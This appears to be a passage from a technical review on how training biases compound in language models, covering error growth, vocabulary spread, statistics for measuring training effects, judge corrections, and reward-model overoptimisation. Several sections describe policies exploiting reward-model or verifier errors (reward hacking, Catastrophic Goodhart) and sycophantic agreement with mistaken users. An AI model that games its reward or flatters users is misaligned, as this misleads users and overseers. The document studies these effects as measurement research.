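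Mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps when a model doesn't recover from them. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the first mistake can come at any step, and a model that never recovers is wrong at every step after it. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, a model that always recovers immediately makes 0.1 mistakes on average, and one that never recovers makes 4.9. At 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8.

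This worst case occurs only when a mistake leads to situations that the demonstrations don't cover and the model can't easily recover. If a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost, Ross and colleagues show that the total grows only as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the model reaches. Their remedy is to let the model act, have the expert label those situations, and retrain the model on them too. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, but a biased grader may score them.

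Next-token prediction is a form of imitation learning, so the theory is relevant to pretraining and to fine-tuning on example answers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, with the usual training loss, a model's shortfall in reward relative to the expert need not grow with the length of the task. This result requires that the model can represent the expert exactly, that it shares parameters across steps, and that the total reward stays within a fixed range. If every step can add to the shortfall, growth is linear for an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, but can be quadratic for one that acts partly at random.

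No language model represents its target exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that error can then grow with length again. Even if the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the target distribution over whole texts, next-token prediction can produce a model whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the length. Other methods avoid this in principle but take too much computation to be practical. Theory alone therefore can't tell us how fast errors grow in real models.

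### What long tasks show

Sinha and colleagues measured error growth with a deliberately simple task in which models look up a number for each word and keep a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, they edited the conversation history to contain more or fewer past errors. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reason before answering.

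Newer models still lose accuracy over long tasks. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields, asked them to make an edit, and then asked them to reverse it. A perfect model would return the original document. The table shows how much of the original survived, and how much would have survived if each edit and reversal had lost the same share as the first.

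| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | At a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

The errors that Laban and colleagues describe as compounding accumulate more slowly than a constant rate would imply, perhaps because the most fragile parts of a document are damaged first. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored nearly the same after two edits but were almost 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed the difference.

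Success rates on tasks of different lengths are harder to interpret. The evaluation organisation METR measures how often AI agents complete tasks that take people minutes or hours. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant per minute of human working time. He has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

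Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data can't establish that the risk of failure declines during a task. Suppose agents fail at a rate of 10% per hour on half of the tasks and 50% per hour on the other half. The overall failure rate is 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third, even though the rate on each task stays constant, because the surviving runs are increasingly those on easy tasks. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish a real decline from this selection effect. For five leading models in METR's older dataset, Zhao's analysis favours a risk that rises on average during a task. However, the analysis relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in the newer dataset the result depends on the source of the human completion times.

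### Model vocabulary in human writing and speech

People read far more model-written text than they did a few years ago, and some of its vocabulary has spread. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.19 million biomedical papers for 379 words that language models favour. They projected each word's frequency from its trend in 2018–2022 and compared the projection with actual use. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts instead of the expected 33%. If models had edited a share β of the abstracts, and every edited abstract contained the word, then

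β = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%

Not every edited abstract contains "these", so 25% is a minimum. Holzwarth and colleagues use many words together to estimate that models had helped to write 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The estimates assume that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend.

*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall, 2026) covers 1.25 million articles from one publisher and found that some LLM-associated terms declined between 2024 and 2025 while others became more common. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found smaller increases in AI-associated words in news writing than in scientific English.

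Unscripted speech is better evidence of people's own word habits than written text, where a word like "delve" can come from a model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed 824,634 conversational podcast episodes for *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), whose data now extend to April 2026. For each word ChatGPT favours, they estimated how often speakers would have used it without ChatGPT by combining unaffected words with a similar history of use.

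In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. "Delve" later fell to 15% below the estimate, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. By then people had begun to mock "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less.

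### Did preference training put the words there?

The spread of these words doesn't show which stage of training produced them. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the most direct case that preference training is the cause. They had the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue about 9,850 scientific abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words with the pretrained model and 124.9 times with the post-trained one, a factor of 29. They also recruited raters, mostly in Africa, to choose between abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained many more of the overused words. The raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.10, close to the length gap of 0.12 used in earlier examples.

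The result fits the argument that training enlarges slight preferences, but it is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant based on a test that treats all 4,039 choices as independent. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between raters and between pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 52.4% share is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The z-score of 33 they report is for a comparison with zero, not with 50%.

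This preference alone also can't easily explain the size of the effect. Under the ideal solution, a gap of 0.10 multiplies a word's odds by 29 only if λ is about 0.03. The measured gap is also for whole abstracts with many such words, so the gap for any one word is probably smaller.

In models with public checkpoints from each training stage, these habits seem to come mostly from fine-tuning on example answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers and compared them with those of 105 other models. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the group's most common answer 23% of the time after pretraining and 54% after fine-tuning, before any preference training. Part of that increase comes from learning to answer questions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also finds that the style is strongest after fine-tuning, except in news and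 scientific abstracts, where later stages add to it. But older models often write the example answers, so some of these habits could come from those models' preference training.

The link is better supported for formatting. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 7B used bold 1.1 times per response after fine-tuning and 6.1 times after DPO. Results from open models may still not apply to commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that commercial models use a Mandarin sentence pattern 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints it tested used the pattern fewer than 0.5 times, below the human rate of 0.9.

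### The same person, many times

Yakura and colleagues also tested whether one conversation can change a person's word choice. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Three minutes after the game, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed the pattern.

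This is a large effect from a single session, but it doesn't show that further sessions add to it. The recursion used earlier for successive models also applies to shifts in a person. If a fixed share of the accumulated shift fades between conversations, the total levels off, however long the person keeps using the model.

The overall shift may be even smaller, because some people ignore advice, others check it, and a few react against it. If an answer persuades 2% of its readers and puts off 1%, the net shift is 1%. Use of "delve" fell below its expected level, which suggests that a whole population can overcorrect. But people can correct only what they notice, and a slight bias in advice is harder to notice than an odd word. Corrections also don't undo harm already done in individual cases, such as when someone has taken a wrong dose.

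Longer trials of chatbots have found small effects or had trouble measuring them. In the randomised trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people used a wellbeing app about three and a half days a week. The standardised effects on calm and wellbeing were 0.04, and the trial found no effect on negative feelings. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that its 28-day trial may have been too short, relied largely on self-reports and had no group without a chatbot. Small studies can easily miss such effects, because a trial that measured each person once would need almost 10,000 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.04 standard deviations.

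To test whether a model's small effects on a person add up, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two versions of the model that differ only in one trained habit, and measure the people repeatedly. If they do add up, the difference between the groups should grow with the number of conversations. A follow-up after people stop using the model would show how much of that difference fades. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has part of this design, with several surveys and a follow-up after four weeks, but it compares a chatbot with word games, not two versions of a chatbot.

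In a population, the shift should be largest among the heaviest users and should follow changes in the model. The podcast data don't include how much each speaker used ChatGPT. The decline of "delve" followed a change of model but also coincided with the public mockery, so we can't tell from these data how much each contributed.

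## How the total effect is measured

To find out what training did to a model, developers can give it the same prompts before and after training, inspect the versions in between, and train it again with one part of the training left out.

### From counting to retraining

The simplest method is to count how often a behaviour occurs before and after training, using the same prompts and sampling settings. If sycophantic answers rise from 10% to 15%, training changed the model, but the counts don't show which part of training caused the rise, because an update usually combines new data, new rewards and new settings. Counts from live use are even weaker evidence, because users may also have changed what they ask.

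Counting at every checkpoint lets developers see when a behaviour starts to rise. If the rise starts when they switch on a reward, that reward may be the cause, but it can't explain a rise that began earlier. Developers can also count separately on prompts where the reward applied and prompts where it didn't, as OpenAI did for creature words. Subtracting the second rise from the first is a common way to remove anything that affected both groups, but it would be misleading here. Creature words grew by nearly the same proportion in both groups, so the reward's effect would appear to be near zero, even though the reward probably affected both.

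Another method is to record a trusted score beside the training reward, for example from a longer test suite or from human labels on a sample of responses. When a policy exploits an error, the training reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a fine-tuned judge in which the two scores diverged near step 450, and a run against a logic checker in which they diverged from about step 250. This method needs fairly few labels, because both scores apply to the same responses and only the disagreements matter. With about 1,100 responses per checkpoint, a developer would probably detect a rise from 5% to 8% in the share of responses that pass the training reward but fail the trusted score. The growth of the gap is more informative than its size, since Zhang's Python runs had a large gap from the start and lost almost no accuracy. A trusted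 score for correctness also doesn't measure tone or vocabulary.

The only direct test of whether a signal caused a change is to retrain without that signal. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B against the reward model Skywork-V2-8B with and without a penalty on length, using four random seeds per setting. With the strongest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, the model's stated confidence was 0.84 instead of 0.80, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, was 41% instead of 56%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The damage therefore came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning against this reward model. Comparing the penalised model with its starting point could not have separated their effects.

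Removal experiments need many training runs because runs that differ only in their random seeds give different results, and sampling more responses from each run doesn't reduce that variation. If a signal's effect is as large as the standard deviation between runs, a developer needs about 17 runs with the signal and 17 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the effect is twice as large, about six of each are enough.

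Removing one signal at a time can also give results that are hard to interpret. If either of two signals is enough to produce a habit, removing only one has no effect. Testing every combination of five removals takes 32 models, not counting repeat runs. Under GRPO, removing a signal also gives the others more weight, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the total reward.

### How many responses a comparison needs

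Statisticians usually plan a test to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. To compare a rate p₁ before training with a rate p₂ after it, each model has to write

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent responses. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

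| Change | Test | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | One behaviour | 700 |
| 50% to 51% | One behaviour | 39,000 |
| 50% to 51% | One behaviour, same prompts for both models | 7,800 |
| 50% to 51% | 1,000 candidate behaviours | 120,000 |
| 1 to 2.75 per 10,000 | One word | 96,000 |
| 1 to 2.75 per 10,000 | 1,000 candidate words | 294,000 |

The word in the table becomes 175% more common, as "goblin" did in ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not publish how often "goblin" actually appeared. A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss such a change. Even after the rise, there is a 76% chance that none of the answers contains the word.

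The responses have to be independent, but several responses to the same prompt usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a verifier's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same prompt. By the Kish formula, those eight responses count as only 1.7 independent ones.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number, because differences in difficulty between prompts then affect both models alike. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the variance of the difference on one prompt as

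variance of the difference = 2 × variance of one result × (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. If the models agree on 90% of the prompts, r is about 0.8 and the requirement falls by four-fifths, from 39,000 to 7,800. Pairing helps less with rare words, since two models will seldom use the same rare word on the same prompt.

Testing many behaviours produces false alarms. At the 5% level, tests of 1,000 behaviours that haven't changed produce about 50. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues used it in their automated search for reward-model biases and accepted that it might discard some real ones. With 1,000 candidates, the correction roughly triples the number of responses needed to detect a bias of the same size. Researchers can use fewer responses by picking a few promising candidates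 with one set and testing only those on a fresh set.

### Correcting a judge's count

A program can count goblins, but someone has to judge whether an answer is sycophantic. If that is a language model, its mistakes distort the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

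true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / J

Here the false-positive rate is the share of responses without the behaviour that the judge flags anyway, and J is again 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Developers estimate the error rates on a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 30% of the responses that aren't sycophantic and misses 10% of those that are, so J is 0.6. It flags 36% of a model's responses before training and 39% afterwards. The corrected rates are (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 10% and (0.39 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 15%. The judge's raw rates are therefore too high, and they rise by only 3 percentage points while the corrected rate rises by 5.

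The calibration set also adds uncertainty. With 100 sycophantic and 100 other responses in it, the 95% interval around the corrected 10% extends about 13 points either way, however many responses the judge reads. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more of whichever kind of response contributes most to the uncertainty. Here, that would narrow the interval to about 10 points either way. The five-point rise is known to within about one point, because an error in the estimated false-positive rate shifts both corrected figures equally. This holds only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both models.

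A judge's errors are hardest to correct for when the behaviour being measured is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar and calibrated it on 164 pairs. The judge misclassified 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Even with a rate that low, more than three-quarters of a judge's flags would be false if the behaviour it was looking for occurred in 1% of responses. Three errors in 94 are also compatible with a true false-positive rate of anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the correction could not distinguish a behaviour that occurs in 1% of responses from one that never occurs.

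### When the judge's errors depend on style

The correction fails when training changes how often the judge errs. Suppose the share of sycophantic answers stays at 10%, but the new model writes more warmly and the judge now flags 35% of its harmless answers instead of 30%. The flagged rate rises from 36% to 40.5%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 17.5%. The false rise grows from 4.5 points to 7.5 because dividing by J enlarges the effect of the judge's new errors as well as any real change.

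Such style differences are common. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that judges' style biases could disadvantage models trained on text with little markdown formatting. In one of Li's datasets, a judge reversed a nine-point difference between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the trusted score ignored.

Li's main experiment measured how much error this causes when developers compare a new version with an old one. It used 35 coding agents that had attempted the same 250 software problems, with the projects' own tests as the trusted score. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed solutions from stronger agents. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed solutions, depending on the agent. Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the uncorrected difference in judged scores was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting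 the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is sampling noise, which the correction enlarges by dividing it by J. The tests are also imperfect, and Li has not yet had people review the solutions independently.

A correction can make a wrong result look certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

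### Using labels from the model under test

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption that a judge's errors carry over from one model to another. People label a random sample of the new model's own responses, and the judge reads both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

rate in the human labels + w × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

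The weight w depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the human labels. If they don't correlate at all, the best w is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. Suppose people find sycophancy in 12% of 500 responses, while the judge flags 38% of those 500 and 40% of 50,000 others. The labelled sample then probably contains slightly too few sycophantic responses. With w = 0.25, the estimate rises by a quarter of the two-point difference, from 12% to 12.5%. A judge that flags warm answers too often does so in both samples, so the bias cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

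Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that prediction-powered inference uses labels more efficiently than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test set. Their argument assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. That assumption is the one most in doubt when measuring small biases, so prediction-powered inference is the safer choice, even though it needs new labels for every model. It can still give wrong estimates when the judge is bad. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true lead of 4.8.

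The method also reduces the labelling needed only modestly. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, n labels used with the judge give the same precision as up to n / (1 − ρ²) labels alone. For the judge in the example, 500 labels become equivalent to about 600. The reduction is usually smaller when two models answer the same prompts, because pairing has already removed much of the variation that the judge could explain. With 80 labelled problems, the judges in Li's main experiment narrowed the interval for a difference between versions by only 5%, equivalent to saving about a tenth of the labels. At that rate, detecting a one-point change near 50% would still take about 7,000 prompts with two human labels each.

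Readers of a judged comparison can't tell from the scores alone which of these problems apply. Fiedler asks researchers to state whether scores are raw or corrected and whether the models shared a calibration set, and publish the judge's error rates and J for each model with intervals. A clear difference in J between the models is a reason to weaken the claim, but a small difference does not prove that sharing a calibration set was safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models had almost equal accuracy and no clear difference in J, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

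### Why tests on fixed data mislead

Many audits score a fixed set of responses collected before training, which may not include the kinds the policy writes later. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. An audit on the weak model's answers would have missed most of the verifier's errors on the strong model's answers.

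Lamparth and colleagues prove that better scoring of a fixed test set can't solve this. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction for one of its biases and the same test data, but different reference policies. Any score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward. But after optimisation, the correction works without side effects in one case and with a side effect in another. In the third case it shifts the bias to a different property, and in the fourth it lowers the true reward without shifting the bias to another property. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to examine responses from policies optimised with and without the correction, and measure other properties besides the one they corrected. They can get these responses with little compute by using best-of-N sampling or a short training run.

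Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *ECHO*. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations by how severe the consequences would be. On 600 unseen lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote text itself, 96% of its samples degenerated, nearly all into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed in a similar way.

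Ranking accuracy stayed high because it depends only on the difference between two scores. In this experiment, a response's score was its average log-probability per token. If the better response falls from −2 to −20 and the worse one from −3 to −22, the gap between them widens from 1 to 2 and the ranking looks more secure. But the better response's tokens are now, on average, about 66 million times less likely, and the lost probability has moved to text that appears in neither response.

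The researchers traced the collapse to a shift in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token's probabilities. The shift was nearly the same for good and bad responses, so the training loss barely penalized it. Adding the shift to an untrained model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of its effect from the collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate responses on 60 prompts from 100% to zero. These are also removal experiments, but they target a change inside the model instead of a training signal.

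Most preference training is unlikely to fail this badly. The loss in the main experiments kept widening the gap between responses until the better one led by about 42 per token on the log scale. Standard DPO largely stops at about 0.3, and its runs did not fail this way even with three times the usual training. Most settings also had only one seed. But a milder form of the problem may be more common. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback with various losses, higher accuracy at ranking unseen responses was associated with lower scores for the generated text from two independent reward models, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79.

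Looking inside the model at each checkpoint might have given a warning. In seven of nine model families with snapshots every 50 steps, the token that later took over was already among the eight tokens that the shift favoured most, in one case 1,200 steps beforehand. Li and colleagues examined these signals only after the runs had finished, so they haven't shown that a developer could act on them in time.

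### Biases nobody has named

Except for that internal signal, every method here requires a person or a model to choose what to measure. For single words, developers can avoid that choice by counting every word in the vocabulary. If they test 50,000 words, they need about 400,000 answers from each model to detect a word whose use rises from 1 to 2.75 per 10,000 answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote more than ten times that many answers during training.

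Most behaviours can't be counted this way. An invented quotation or an unwarranted agreement has no fixed wording, so someone has to describe it before anyone can count it. Automated searches and auditing agents can propose descriptions, but only of patterns in the responses they examine.

Averages can also hide a change in a behaviour that developers do measure. If training makes answers to beginners longer and answers to experts shorter, the average length may stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their own measures, which are averages, would miss this. They also say that a successful test can establish only that a correction has not shifted the bias to any of the properties measured. The correction could still have shifted it to some other property.

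## What can be guaranteed and what can be corrected

The fourth premise of the argument is that nothing corrects a shift before it becomes large. A mathematical limit on how far a policy can move for a given error in its reward could keep the shift small, and so could developers' corrections to the reward, the labels or the updates. The known limits are mostly too weak to help, and each correction works for only some kinds of error.

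### Small errors everywhere, or only on average

Suppose a reward model's score is within ε of the true reward on every possible response. In the ideal KL-penalised policy, the weight e^(r/λ) is then off by at most a factor of e^(ε/λ), and so is the sum that rescales the probabilities. The probability of any response therefore changes by at most a factor of

e^(2ε/λ)

The length gap of 0.12 amounts to an error of +0.06 on long answers and −0.06 on short ones. The bound then allows a factor of 3.3 at λ = 0.1 and about 163,000 at λ = 0.01, so it guarantees little unless ε is well below λ. Developers also can't check that the bound holds, because they can't score every possible response.

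A reward model's average error can be estimated, but a small average guarantees little about the policy after optimisation. For example, a reward model might be exact except on one response, which it overrates by 20 points and which the reference policy writes once in a million times. Its average error is 0.00002. Yet at λ = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of that response by e^20, or about 485 million, and writes it 99.8% of the time. The average weights each error by how often the reference policy writes the response, and optimisation changes those frequencies.

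*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, gives a general result of this kind. A bound on a reward model's expected error doesn't in general guarantee that the trained policy has low regret, meaning that its true reward is close to the best achievable. Real training might never come across a one-in-a-million response, but then the policy is protected because the search is limited, not because the reward model is accurate.

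### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Developers can instead limit how far the policy moves. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how much the rate of any behaviour can change, whatever the errors in the reward. If the KL divergence between the original and trained policies is at most K nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the rate can change by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so any change is possible.

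Ordinary training easily goes that far. The divergence for a whole response adds up over its tokens, so 200 tokens at 0.01 nats each make 2 nats. Shifting the odds between two words from 50/50 to 57/43 produces a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Even without training, choosing the best of 16 responses moves the distribution by about 1.8 nats.

A tight limit is also less effective at preventing large relative increases in rare behaviours. With a limit of 0.02 nats, a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of responses can become about twelve times as common, rising to about 1.2%.

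### Extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if some of the reward model's errors are extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is very large. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

For example, suppose that one response in t² has an error above t. One response in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that raises this share to one in a thousand gains at least one point of average reward, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.006 nats. Gaining a point from errors above one million requires a divergence of about 0.00001 nats. The policy can thus gain any amount of false reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, and its true reward need not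 improve. If only one response in e^t has an error above t, the tail is light, and gaining a point from errors above 1,000 requires a divergence of nearly 1 nat.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the ideal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But the policy's behaviour can still become biased. For example, a length bias unrelated to quality satisfies the condition, and training would then make the answers both better and longer. They also suspect that real errors are not independent of the true reward.

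Tests of two open reward models found no clear sign of heavy tails. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could exploit while staying close to the original model. Using the best string in 1% of responses would add about 0.02 points of reward and require a KL divergence of 13 nats. Both reward models are now old, and 16,000 samples can't rule out extreme scores that are much rarer. Verifiers that give only 0 or 1 avoid heavy tails because their errors are bounded, although bounded rewards didn't prevent the collapse with the trigger word "python".

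### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true reward as a policy moves away from its starting point. They used one reward model as a "gold standard", trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against those. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curve for reinforcement learning is

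gain in gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

where the constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If the formula holds that far out, the whole gain has gone by the time the KL divergence is e², or 7.4, times its value at the peak.

In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the trained reward model's score at a given KL distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. Stopping an unpenalised run at the same distance would have given about the same gold score.

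Later work extended the curve more than it changed it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

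√(min(ln M, K))

They tested the effect of the amount of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variance. It implies that going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only 12%. It also suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the budget is about 5.7 nats, far beyond the point where Pinsker's inequality stops giving a useful bound.

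In the two studies with a gold model, the same model labels the data and scores the result. If it favours long answers, extra length appears on the curve as an improvement. Stopping at the peak therefore limits errors from fitting a reward model to limited data, but a policy trained on human labels could still have the raters' full bias at that point.

### Penalising a known bias

If developers know which behaviour a reward model favours, they can subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. For a prompt x in which the user is mistaken, they consider every policy that agrees with the user no more often than the reference policy does, and choose the one closest to the ideal RLHF policy. The result is the same as subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing response:

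c(x) = max(0, λ × ln(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If agreeing responses score 0.12 higher than otherwise identical corrections, c(x) is 0.12. The penalty doesn't change how training ranks agreeing responses against each other, or corrections against each other, so it largely preserves other improvements.

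The right penalty can differ from the average gap. In the earlier example, every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of the corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 5, so the average gap is 0.95. The formula gives a penalty of 0.79 at λ = 2. It gives no penalty at λ = 0.5, where training already reduces agreement.

A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds sycophancy constant on average. They have not trained a model with either version, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Both versions require a detector that identifies when a response endorses the user's view, even if only through selective framing, and developers must know that the user is wrong. A policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the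 detector misses. The penalty also only keeps sycophancy at its starting level, so if the reference policy agrees with 30% of mistaken users, the trained policy will too.

### Correcting for known error rates

When a verifier's errors are random and developers know how often they occur, they can correct the updates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. The backward correction changes the reward:

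corrected reward = (verdict − false-positive rate) / J

If a verifier has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.7. The corrected reward is then 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. Right answers get an average reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But if J is small, dividing by it makes the updates very noisy.

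The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. In the same example, it gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected answers a weight of −0.8. The weights average zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training works by making wrong answers less likely. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers.

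Neither correction works if developers apply it before GRPO's usual normalisation, which subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. Both corrections change the rewards of all accepted responses by one amount and those of all rejected responses by another, and normalisation cancels that change. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalised advantages. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with a rule-based verifier, whose main fault is rejecting correct answers.

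| Model | Before training | Plain verifier | Rechecked rejections | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points, but part of that gain may come from dropping the normalisation rather than from repairing the errors. Random errors shrink the average update by the factor J but don't change its direction, so in theory a correction only restores the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. Overturning wrong rejections targets the same errors directly, yet three of the four models did worse with it than with the plain verifier, though the small model that rechecks answers may also have accepted some wrong ones.

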